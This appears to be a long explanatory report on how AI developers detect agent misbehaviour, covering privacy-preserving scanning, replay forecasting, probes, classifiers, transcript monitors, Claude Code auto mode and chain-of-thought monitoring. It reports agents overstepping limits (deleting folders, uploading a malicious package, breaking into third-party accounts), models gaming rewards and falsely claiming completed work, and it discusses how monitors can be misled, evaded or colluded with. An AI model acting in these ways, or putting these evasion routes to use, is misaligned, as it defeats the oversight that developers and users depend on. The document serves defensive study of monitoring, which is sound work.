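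### Scanning without staff reading

Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, had entered public beta by 25 November. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including large banks. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the flags go directly to the customer, whose staff can decide what happened.

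OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing. The company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related interactions without showing the text to OpenAI staff. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer that appeals can choose to share the conversation.

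The DeepLearning.AI article objects that both schemes keep out the developer's employees but not its software. Wherever a record is stored, the developer's program has to read it unencrypted to scan it. When the article appeared, neither company had shown in detail how this would work or published an independent audit. OpenAI has since issued a technical paper. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private-computing team, argues that such architectures can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone, but lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates are a particular worry because a customer who has examined one version of the scanner has no assurance about what the next version will report.

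A developer could store even less by keeping one risk score per session and deleting the text. In the thirty-session example, the scores would be enough to identify the suspicious account. But this works only for signs the developer thought of in advance. If it discovers a fault in its model in October, July's scores will not show whether the fault was already present.

Both companies built their schemes mainly to catch misuse, and it is less clear how much either scheme will reveal about misbehaviour by the models themselves. Anthropic mentions autonomous misbehaviour as one of the dangers of its new models, but none of the signals it lists is specific to that danger. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues to act after its user tells it to stop. If Private Safety Processing flags such a case, the customer is well placed to judge it because the customer knows what it asked the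 agent to do. OpenAI can count the alerts but cannot read the transcripts to find out why the agent continued. If the same fault appears once at each of 200 customers, each may reasonably treat it as an isolated accident.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

Developers also want to know what people ordinarily do with their models, and they can learn this without reading any one person's conversations. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (2024).

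Clio starts with a sample of conversations. A Claude model reads each one and writes a short answer to a fixed question, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups similar embeddings. Claude reads some of the answers in each group and writes a title and description for the group, again without private details.

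Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, because a description of three people's conversations might identify one of them. A model then filters out descriptions that still seem to identify someone. Anthropic's analysts see the remaining groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. In a test on artificial conversations whose subjects the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy.

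Grouping works well for patterns that many conversations share. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. The accounts were detectable because their prompts had a similar structure, even though no single conversation broke the rules.

The same process hides rare events. Suppose agents wrongly delete a folder in one of every 100,000 sessions, so a sample of a million sessions contains about ten such deletions. If Clio is set to summarize what the user wanted, the ten summaries will mention tidying up files, and Clio will group them with thousands of successful clean-ups. If an analyst instead sets it to summarize anything the agent did that the user did not want, the ten might form their own group, but Clio will discard that group if the minimum size is 50.

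With these invented numbers, it would take about five million sessions to reach the minimum. The deletions would also have to come from enough different accounts, so an agent that went wrong a thousand times for one customer would still not appear. Raising the sample size therefore does not solve the problem, and lowering the minimum would weaken the privacy protection. The developer could publish only a count of the "yes" answers, ten in a million, and learn roughly how common the fault is, but it would know almost nothing about what the agents had done.

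### What Anthropic could learn about autonomy

Anthropic applied this kind of analysis to agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the public API to find out how much people let agents do without supervision.

The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds before the agent stopped, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for problems, which is sensible as long as they can see the problems.

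About half of the agents' tool calls on the API concerned software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though a Claude model made these judgements from limited context and could be wrong. Even 0.8% is a lot of actions when agents make millions of calls.

The API data also consisted of separate tool calls rather than complete sessions. The researchers could see that an agent had sent an email, for instance, but not the twenty actions that led to it. They could not tell whether the customer's software held the email for approval, or whether a risky-looking call came from a test. The study describes how people use agents and what they permit, but it cannot give a rate of misbehaviour, because that requires knowing what each user asked for.

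### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI has used real conversations to measure a model's misbehaviour before its release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model graded them for 20 known kinds of bad output, including disallowed content such as hate speech. After the release, the researchers graded real replies in the same way and compared the two sets of results.

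The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and software removed identifying information first. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Enterprise, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The main results therefore provide little evidence about business customers, whose agents may have access to the most valuable systems.

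The table gives some of the researchers' forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. They made the forecasts by replaying conversations from GPT-5.2.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have completed work that it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
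| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Falsely claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The replay correctly forecast that false statements about tools would triple. It also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. Its worst error was on the browser trick, which the researchers call calculator hacking. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, and they attribute the gap mainly to differences between the replay software and the live product.

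The forecasts were generally good at predicting large changes. Among categories of disallowed content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay's average score across all 20 categories was no better than that of a forecast that assumed nothing would change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered. Williams and colleagues explain in more detail that they registered a first set before the release, then improved the software and replaced the forecasts after the release, though before anyone on the team had seen the results.

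Calculator hacking was also the method's main discovery, although only in hindsight. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and auditing a replay would have found it before that model's release. The researchers knew of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT over the period, so the method's success rests on a single case, and that fault was fairly common.

They also calculated how common a new fault must be for their audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic to be likely to catch it. They assumed that the audit would notice any fault that occurred at least ten times. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, a fault with a rate of 0.00286% should occur about 20 times, and the probability of fewer than ten occurrences is 0.5%. If there are up to ten new faults at or above that rate, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on an automated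 auditor recognising a new kind of misbehaviour after ten examples.

Replay also largely keeps models from recognising a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. It gave that label to at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests.

Agents are harder to replay, since their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. A model that tried to pick out the real session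 chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The replays suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

Researchers without access to OpenAI's logs can make similar forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to its release. Those forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's private data. WildChat is still of some use, but its older chats contain few of the long tasks that people now give to agents.

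### Complaints and ratings

Users can tell a developer about misbehaviour that its monitors miss, because they know what they asked for. A complaint also often comes with permission to read the conversation. This helps when privacy controls would otherwise stop engineers from reading it, as they did when Anthropic was investigating faults in Claude in 2025.

Most dissatisfied users never file a report, so OpenAI has also searched conversations for signs of displeasure. It used models to find places where the user's mood worsened and to assess whether ChatGPT had done something wrong to cause it. The search covered only past conversations from users who allow this use of their data. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.

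Checking whether a user's mood worsens helps a reviewer choose where to look first, but it misses most conversations with violations. If mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they account for only about 10% of conversations with violations. In the other 90%, users did not seem to mind, perhaps because they never discovered that the model had invented a source or skipped part of the work.

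Misbehaviour that pleases the user is worse still. On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training pushes the model to increase. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and OpenAI concluded that the new signal had helped weaken another that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, the company's standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released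 the update because of the good evaluation and trial results, a decision it later called wrong.

The ratings helped to make the model more flattering, and OpenAI then took similar signs of approval from users as evidence that the model had improved. A developer that trains on a measure of satisfaction cannot treat that measure as independent evidence that the training went well. In its later work on users' moods, OpenAI said that it used sentiment only to find conversations worth inspecting and did not train models to improve users' sentiment.

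A former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company missed ChatGPT's sycophancy because it had not run the right tests. That seems correct, and real conversations can only partly make up for missing tests. Two of the replay study's 20 categories come close to sycophancy (encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusional beliefs), but none covers ordinary flattery.

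## Choosing a detector

A detector checks the records that a developer may inspect. It can be anything from a one-line rule that costs almost nothing to a frontier model that reads a whole transcript and reasons about it. Developers usually combine several, because cheap detectors can check every action as it happens, while expensive ones are better at distinguishing a deletion the user requested from one the user would have forbidden.

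| Detector | What it reads | What it outputs | Cost and delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or network alarm | Commands, file locations, network traffic | A block or an alarm | Almost none | Whether the user wanted the action |
| Trained text classifier | Prompts and outputs | A score for one kind of harm | Small; fast enough to block | Harm unlike its training examples |
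| Language model as monitor | Some or all of the transcript | A verdict, often with reasons | Up to the cost of the monitored model; slower if it reasons | Whatever the text omits or misrepresents |
| Probe | Activations | A score, if necessary for every token | Very small; available while the model is writing | Behaviour unlike its training examples |
| Activation-to-text tool | Activations | A description or answer in words | That of running another language model | Errors in its own descriptions |

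### Fixed rules and network alarms

A fixed rule compares something a machine can observe with a list or a limit. Anthropic's computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, so an agent running on one cannot reach an unapproved address, whatever its reasons for trying. In April Anthropic also described a rule that lets only approved software run on employees' devices, and a cap on how fast data can leave sensitive environments.

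The cap on upload speed is mainly meant to protect model weights, which take up several terabytes. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying two terabytes would take more than two days, giving security staff time to notice. The cap would not stop an agent from sending out a password, because passwords are so small. Network rules also can't detect whether a user asked for an upload to an approved website.

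Rules also fail when someone sets them up wrongly. Before the July incidents, Anthropic had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment to keep its models off the internet. When a partner left the connection open, there was no second layer to stop the models.

A rule can also be too broad. Users of Claude Code can list commands that the agent may run without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about 43% of its command-line users had approved an entire interpreter, the program that runs code in a language such as Python. Another 5% had approved every command. An interpreter can run almost anything, so a rule that checks only its name reveals very little about what the agent will do, and a detector has to read the code to find out.

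### Classifiers trained on text

A classifier learns from labelled examples to score text, and the developer chooses the score at which it raises a flag. A lower threshold flags more bad cases but also more harmless ones. Anthropic's generally released models come with classifiers that read inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware.

These classifiers are well suited to detecting misuse because the evidence is often in the words of the request. They are poorly suited to detecting an agent that exceeds its instructions, because a command like "delete the old database" can be sensible or disastrous depending on the session.

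Anthropic can't use its cyber classifiers in ordinary cybersecurity evaluations because the exercise asks the model to attack something, and the classifiers flag too much of it. After the July incidents, Anthropic ran the classifiers on the transcripts, and they flagged the instructions before the models had done anything wrong. A developer measuring a model's hacking ability therefore has to turn these classifiers off in the tests where an agent is most likely to attack a stranger's computer. It needs another detector that allows the exercise and flags only what the model does outside it.

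### A language model that reads the transcript

A developer can also give a language model a transcript and instructions on what to look for, then ask for a verdict. The monitor needs no new training, and the developer can change its target by rewriting the instructions. After the July incidents, for example, Anthropic added a monitor to its internal API traffic with instructions to look for similar cases. A language model can also compare what the user requested with what the agent did, which is usually what matters for identifying misbehaviour.

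Monitoring every interaction with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of running the service, according to the Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A developer can save money by using a smaller monitor or by asking for an immediate yes or no. A monitor that reasons before answering costs more and takes longer, but it has a chance to work through a complicated case. Anthropic's monitor of prompts and completions at first answered immediately, and the company later switched to a version that reasons. Its monitor of completions sometimes failed to flag a harmful action that the agent had considered and then rejected, even when the signal was clear enough that Anthropic wanted to see it.

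This kind of monitor can only use what is in the text. If a command prints "done" after deleting the wrong files, and nothing later in the session refers to them, the monitor may be unable to detect the error. The text can also mislead it, as Anthropic found when it tested its monitors on the July transcripts.

### Anthropic's two-stage pipeline

The pipeline Anthropic described in April uses language models at several points. Suppose the agent repairing the nightly backup lacks permission to delete an archive folder. It writes that it will use an administrator's key it found, and then deletes the folder. The completion-only monitor reads this reasoning and the command, and flags them. That flag sends the exchange to the other first-stage monitor, which also reads the prompt and may find that the engineer had told the agent to leave the archive alone.

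The flagged exchange then goes to a second stage, which removes common kinds of false positive, discarding about 95% of flags from the prompt-and-completion monitor. A summarising tool describes pieces of the remaining material and then combines the descriptions, so that the most worrying actions reach a researcher. This process produced about 30 summaries a week in April.

The first stage flags about 1% of the exchanges it inspects, so a million exchanges would produce 10,000 flags, of which 500 would survive the filter. Many of those 500 would come from the same sessions, because the monitor runs repeatedly as a session grows, but a few researchers still couldn't read them all in full, so the pipeline needs the summaries as well as the filter.

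Each stage can miss real cases, and later stages can't recover them. If the first-stage monitors flag 90% of bad cases and the second stage passes on 80% of those, 72% reach a reviewer. Anthropic regularly changed the second-stage filters without measuring how many real cases the changes caused them to miss. The two mass deletions of computing jobs suggest that a filter built to find sabotage may well discard carelessness, which is much more common than sabotage in what developers have published so far.

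OpenAI now uses more stages. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. These are roughly in order of rising cost. Unlike a monitor that only judges a transcript, an investigative agent can in principle look up facts that the transcript leaves out, such as who owned a deleted file.

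### How a probe works

A probe takes less compute than any other way of using information from inside the model. As a model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, **x**. The simplest probe, a linear one, multiplies each number by a learned weight, then adds the results and a learned constant to get a score, *s* = **w** · **x** + *b*. A standard function converts the score to a value between 0 and 1. The developer trains the probe by running labelled examples through the model and adjusting **w** and *b* until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The model computes **x** anyway, so the only extra work is the probe's arithmetic.

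A probe gives one score per token, and the developer has to turn thousands of scores into one decision. Averaging works badly for long inputs. Suppose ten harmful tokens each score 5, all others score −1, and a message is flagged if its average is above 0. A 20-token message containing the ten harmful tokens averages 2 and is flagged, but a 1,000-token message containing them averages −0.94 and is missed.

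Kramár and colleagues had this problem with probes they built to detect requests for cyberattacks sent to Gemini, Google's main language model. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much. The researchers replaced the average score with the highest single score, or with the highest average within a short moving window, so that a few harmful tokens count for as much in a long document as in a short one. But a long document also gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless document of 100,000 tokens has nearly a 10% chance of being flagged.

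The best of these probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two in a cascade worked better still. The probe's score is final when it is very low or very high, and the language model judges the uncertain cases. Because the probe costs so little, a cascade that sends 2% of cases to the language model costs about a fiftieth as much as using the language model every time. A cascade at about that cost made fewer errors, weighted by their seriousness, than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

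### Probes in production

Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini. The published work covers only users' prompts, so it concerns misuse and does not show whether the probes would detect an agent exceeding its instructions. The new designs also did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. This probe also follows the model's own output, keeping a running summary of the conversation and updating its score at every token. The score should rise when a user makes a harmful request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if the model starts to help. To train the probe to do this, the researchers divided transcripts into short passages and had a language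 model label each one, leaving a passage unlabelled when the labelling process gave no clear answer. A single label for a whole conversation would have taught the probe to treat a refusal as part of the misuse.

The probe caught more harmful passages than Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of difficult but harmless transcripts. Probes usually do worse than language models. But the comparison probably favors the probe, because it had trained on more than a million passages labelled under the same policy as the test. When serving 64 users at once, Beam produced text only 0.6% more slowly with the probe running, but the probe used an additional processor, which adds to the cost.

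Misbehaviour is harder for probes to detect because developers have fewer examples of it to train them on. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task by cheating instead of doing the work, is a promising target. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal in models' activations when they do this, and probes that detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and the paper's title goes further than its finding, since the signal could appear without the model knowing that it is cheating. A monitor can work either way, but the signal must also appear when the model cheats in ways that the training examples did not include.

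OpenAI's decision to put probes at the start of its internal monitoring suggests that it finds them useful for detecting misbehaviour as well. But in a cascade, a very low score from the probe ends the inspection, so any kind of misbehaviour that the probe cannot detect will never reach the stronger language-model monitor behind it. Sending that monitor a small random sample of low-scoring activity would give the developer a chance to discover what the probe misses.

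### Turning activations into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Anthropic has worked on a more flexible method called Activation Oracles, which it describes as training language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. An investigator might ask whether the model was treating its surroundings as a test, without first collecting hundreds of labelled examples.

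A tool that describes a model's internal state in generated text can be wrong. A developer can count a probe's errors on labelled examples, but may have nothing to compare an open-ended description with. Testing the tool on cases where the researchers already know the answer helps, but it doesn't show that the tool is right about an unfamiliar case.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has turned towards safety work that can be useful within about 18 months. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can raise a suspicion that the transcript alone would not, but Anthropic would be unwise to dismiss an alarming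 transcript because a description of the model's internal activity sounded innocent.

### The auto-mode classifier in Claude Code

All these detectors can check actions afterward, but only a fast one can delay every risky action until it has been checked. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which replaces many of the agent's requests for approval with an automated check. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

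Most of the agent's actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules allow actions that only read files, as well as edits inside the project folder, which a user can review and undo. The classifier checks commands, web requests and the starting of sub-agents unless one of the user's narrower rules already allows them. The system ignores users' broadest permissions, such as blanket approval to run an interpreter, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design.

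The classifier first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it answers "no", meaning there is no reason to block, the action runs. If it answers "yes", the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. On ordinary traffic, the quick check alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two checks together block 0.4%. In a session that sends 200 harmless actions to the classifier, this reduces the expected number of wrongful blocks from 17 to fewer than one. However, the slower check also releases some dangerous actions that the quick one had caught.

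The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removed the results because they can include web pages and files containing instructions planted to take over an agent, an attack called prompt injection. A separate scanner checks the results for such instructions before the agent reads them.

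Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. With the combination Anthropic chose, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

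In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Sub-agents need a further check because they get their instructions from another agent. Those instructions appear in the sub-agent's session where the user's request would normally be, so even a task the user never wanted would look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, and reviews what the sub-agent did before returning the result.

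When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the session. In one case inside Anthropic, after an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the employee what to do.

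People are a weak alternative to automated detectors when they face a stream of requests to approve commands. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid participants, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the participants caught 13.6%. The participants were not working on their own projects, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

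### Blocking in tests and training

The blocking monitor that Anthropic added to its test environments in August is stricter than auto mode because it ends the task at the first flag. The difference is reasonable, since a false alarm in a test wastes only one run, while a customer whose agent stopped at every false alarm would soon turn the monitor off.

Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and built a similar monitor for them. Blocking is harder to do safely here because the model learns from its scores. If blocked attempts get low scores and undetected ones can still get high scores, training rewards the model for avoiding detection. Anthropic says it modified the monitor to avoid this. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some of the riskier environments still needed human review or an updated monitor.

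### Stopping an action or reading about it later

An offline monitor, which reviews actions after they run, has more evidence than a blocking monitor, which must evaluate each action beforehand. If an agent deletes a folder, for example, the offline monitor may see a later error message showing that the folder held the only copy of something. It can also connect actions that look harmless separately, and it can take as long as it needs.

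A delay in reading an alert is more harmful when the agent works fast. If an agent acts every ten seconds and someone reads the alert half an hour later, the agent will have taken another 180 actions. Some of these may be impossible to undo, such as sending out a secret that somebody then copies.

Blocking also gives an agent more information than offline monitoring does, because the agent can detect a block and try a variation. In a limited set of replays, Claude Mythos 5 often responded to auto mode's blocks with similar actions, which auto mode blocked again. Offline monitors leave no such trace in the session, and part of Anthropic's case in April was that its model was unlikely to find a way past them without feedback on its attempts. That advantage disappears if the alerts lead to visible restrictions, or if descriptions of the monitors enter later training data.

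A developer should block actions that are dangerous and hard to reverse, and use offline monitoring for patterns that emerge slowly or depend on intentions. As of April, Anthropic had not tested its blocking classifiers against the forms of sabotage that most concerned it, and thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of its blocking measures. It expected offline monitoring to produce evidence of serious misconduct in most of those scenarios. Such evidence would be of little help if it came after model weights had leaked.

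### What the chain of thought adds

Suppose an agent deletes a set of log files. In its reasoning, it might write that the disk is full, or that the logs contain evidence that it used a key it was not supposed to have. The command is the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only actions cannot distinguish routine cleanup from a cover-up. A reviewer can also use the reasoning to decide where to look in a long transcript.

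Anthropic regards auto mode and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary. Auto mode can stop a harmful action even if the agent has hidden its reasons, while a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch an agent whose actions all look acceptable.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain of thought helps with this only if it includes the considerations that drove the action. If the model chooses a harmful action without writing down why, then writes an acceptable-sounding explanation, the monitor will read that explanation rather than the real reasons.

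The institute warned in May that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops, and recent models provide some evidence for this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

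Anthropic argued in February that a complicated plan by Claude Opus 4.6 would leave signs in the visible text. This argument is therefore weaker for Mythos 5.2. A model's ability to solve problems silently makes harmless-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good intentions, though it doesn't show that the model uses this ability to hide anything.

### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that most Python software is installed from, while repeatedly writing that the internet it could reach was a simulation. Anthropic later ran its offline monitor on the transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's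 messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Another of the incidents is evidence against having monitors ignore the reasoning. An internal research model had broken into third parties' accounts, and the same monitor flagged that transcript only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. The actions and results alone did not trigger a flag. A developer that removed all reasoning from the monitor's input would have caught the Mythos 5 case but missed this one.

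Running the monitor once with the reasoning and once without, and investigating if either run raises a flag, would have caught both. This would roughly double the cost, and if each version wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, together they could wrongly flag up to 2%. Those drawbacks seem modest for high-risk evaluations. Anthropic says it is working to make its offline monitoring more robust to biased reasoning.

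This could have happened without Mythos 5 lying. A model that has convinced itself of a convenient belief may write an account that is misleading but sincere, in whatever sense a model can be sincere. Such an account contains no admission of bad intent, so monitors that look for one will do poorly against it.

When a monitor reasons before it answers, its chain of thought may also be unfaithful. In April, Anthropic read a number of its monitors' reasoning traces and judged them reasonably faithful, with no sign that the monitors had detected something and failed to report it. This is a useful spot check, but it relies on the same traces whose reliability is in question.

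### Why developers avoid training on reasoning

If a developer penalises a model for writing "I'll cheat on this test", the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. If cheating still earns a high score on the task, training may well favour the second option. The developer then sees fewer worrying sentences and may believe that the problem has gone away.

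Anthropic therefore tries to keep the chain of thought out of the scores it uses in training. By spring 2026 it had discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally used the chain of thought in scoring. It traced the fault to several misconfigurations in its software for training environments, the sets of tasks that a model practises and is scored on. In April it stopped all changes to those environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software, and it added technical measures to make the mistake less likely.

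The accident matters for monitoring even if it did no visible harm, because a developer that has trained on a model's reasoning cannot easily find out whether the model learned to hide anything. The main place to look is that same reasoning, though behavioural tests and activations provide some independent evidence. The accident also shows that a policy against training on reasoning needs a technical check, as the policy of screening contractors' chats for bioweapons did.

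The pressure can also be indirect. Anthropic uses its training monitors to filter the examples that models learn to imitate. A filter that reads the reasoning may remove an example where the model admits to cheating but keep one where it cheats silently. This is much weaker than penalising the model directly, but over many examples it could push in the same direction.

A safer use of a monitor's findings is to fix whatever encouraged the behaviour. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to a nonexistent "reviewer" and adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. It discarded three days of training by returning to an earlier version of the model, then changed the training environments. The changes gave the model less reason to game its scores, and did not directly penalise it for revealing that it was doing so. OpenAI's October account of its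 monitoring also treats the risk of encouraging models to hide misbehaviour or evade monitoring as a separate problem.

### Monitoring a model with copies of itself

The strongest language model available is often the one that most needs monitoring. When OpenAI announced in March that it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its internal coding agents, a reader objected that a scheming model might not report its own copies, and that people monitor a model because they don't trust it.

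An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that the company had to watch for collusion and measure it. But he thought the most powerful models were, on balance, the best choice for the main monitor, partly because the misbehaviour OpenAI saw was mostly an obsession with completing the task or appearing to. OpenAI also checked each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

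The reply is persuasive for the behaviour that OpenAI described. An agent so eager to finish a task that it works around a restriction has no obvious reason to protect other agents when its task is to find such workarounds. A stronger monitor is also more likely to understand what a complicated command does. The reply is a much weaker answer to the original objection, which concerned a model that has its own aims and shares them with its copies. Evidence that today's agents are overeager cannot show that a future monitor would report a copy with hidden aims.

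Anthropic has looked for collusion more directly. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some chosen at random or by simple text searches instead of by a model's scores, and found few important cases that the model-based scorers had missed. They also placed Mythos Preview in artificial situations where a misaligned monitor might overlook misconduct by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. However, the samples were small, another Claude model did most of the grading, and Anthropic doubted that the situations were realistic.

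Monitors that are copies of the same model can miss the same cases without colluding. If each of two monitors misses 20% of bad cases and their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. If they share the same blind spots, they may both miss the same 20%, and the second catches nothing that the first missed. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent can also share the agent's mistakes, so that a misunderstanding that led the agent to take an action also leads the monitor to approve it.

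Using an older model as the monitor helps only partly. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 monitor Mythos Preview, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. Models from one company share much of their training and may share its faults. A small model trained to imitate the large one could inherit those faults even more directly. A model from another company would probably be more independent, but the developer would have to send its most sensitive transcripts to a competitor or run a competitor's downloadable model itself. Probes and network alarms can't choose to withhold a report, but they are worse at interpreting what they detect.

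monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims about monitoring, including the claim that its monitors can be trusted. Apollo Research, the evaluation company behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. An evaluator with that access could test whether the monitor reports misconduct by its own copies as readily as the same misconduct by an unrelated model.

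## Reviewing alerts and what they have revealed

When a detector flags something suspicious, someone still has to establish what the agent did, whether the user had allowed it, and how much harm it did or could have done. Detectors flag far more transcripts than people have time to read, so software does most of the sorting. The design of that software largely determines which kinds of misbehaviour the developer's staff learn about.

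### From a flag to a finding

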